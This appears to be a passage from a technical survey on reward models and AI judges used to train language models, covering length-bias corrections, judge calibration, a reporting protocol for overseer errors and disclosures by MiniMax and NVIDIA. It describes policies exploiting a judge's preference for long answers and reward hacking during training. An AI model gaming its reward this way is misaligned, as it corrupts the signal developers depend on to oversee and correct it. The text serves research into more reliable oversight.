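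Fixing one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) tested a correction for reward models that favor long responses. Across all responses in one dataset, the correction reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, three of four reward models then favored shorter responses, and their scores depended on length more strongly than before the correction. GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so a developer should test any recalibration within those groups.

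Leaving a judge unchanged can also hurt training. When *SeekJudge* calibrated its judge's scores on rollouts from the training environments, the trained agent succeeded on 38.84% of test tasks in presentation software, compared with 36.52% when it used other data for calibration. This is only one comparison, but it supports calibrating on the kind of output the judge will grade. The safest policy is to change a threshold only after an audit finds a specific fault, and then to collect a new random sample.

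### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a protocol to make studies of overseer errors comparable. It covers six areas:

| Area | What to report |
|---|---|
| Overseer | Its identity, version and answer-extraction settings; what it judges at once; its output limit; the grader used for evaluation, separately |
| Errors | How often it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the current policy's rollouts, or J and its uncertainty, measured when training begins and again when it ends; whether errors are random or systematic; results of deliberate attacks; the rate of invalid responses |
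| Training | Trusted reward beside training reward; the final and best checkpoints; success within several attempts as well as one; variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; baselines trained with random and format-only rewards; benchmarks newer than the model; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without labels | The accuracy of the rewards, not only of the majority answers |
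| Data | Audited references; training examples from other models, filtered by true reward; published verdicts and code |

Some of these items guard against misleading signs of progress. Random rewards raised one Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, and true rewards raised it by 29.1, so a gain on that benchmark doesn't show that an overseer works. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. The protocol also warns against treating entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, as a sign that training is healthy.

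A developer whose pipeline has several overseers should publish the escalation rule, the error rates of each overseer and of the rule as a whole, the monitoring figures for each task type, and the step at which any threshold or reward changed. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), for example, discloses that in a run on tasks with constraints, the developers added a small reward term for length late in training, before the reported checkpoint. Without that disclosure, readers would credit the result to a single reward function.

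### What laboratories disclose

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model, gives an unusually direct account of recalibrating a judge during training. The developers began with reasoning tasks that rules could check, then gradually added ones that needed a model's judgment. Their judge favored long answers. More varied training data, adversarial examples and changes to the judge's architecture often failed to stop the policy from exploiting this. The report describes monitoring length throughout training and recalibrating the judge as soon as answers grew longer without better results. It doesn't give the threshold for recalibration or its frequency.

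The order of training varies even within NVIDIA. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) says that training on all environments at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training in stages. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes separate stages, with verifiable rewards first and human preferences last. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) trains on both together again and sends each rollout to the verifier or reward model for its environment. For the model's reasoning teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash judges mathematics and science answers, while programs have to pass tests.

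Some of the disclosed rewards contain strict precedence rules. In the tool-use run on Nemotron 3.5 Super, a rollout that broke certain prohibitions could earn at most 0, even if it met every other requirement. For a video model, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* sets the advantage to −5 if the reasoning section is malformed, whether or not the answer is correct. Under the GRPO formula given earlier, the lowest possible advantage in a group of 16 is −3.87, so this penalty is larger than the penalty for any ordinary wrong answer.

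Error rates during training are harder to find. The descriptions of reinforcement learning in *MiniMax-M1* and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* don't report how often the judges were wrong about the policy's current outputs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reviews earlier research that used judges' probabilities as rewards and finds none that measured calibration on the policy's own samples during training.

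If a laboratory sends each type of task to a single overseer, its logs will also show no disagreements, however often that overseer is wrong. The laboratory could run a second overseer on a random sample of rollouts without using the second overseer's verdicts as rewards. Disagreements between the two would reveal some of the errors with little extra compute, and trusted checks on the same sample would reveal errors that both overseers share.
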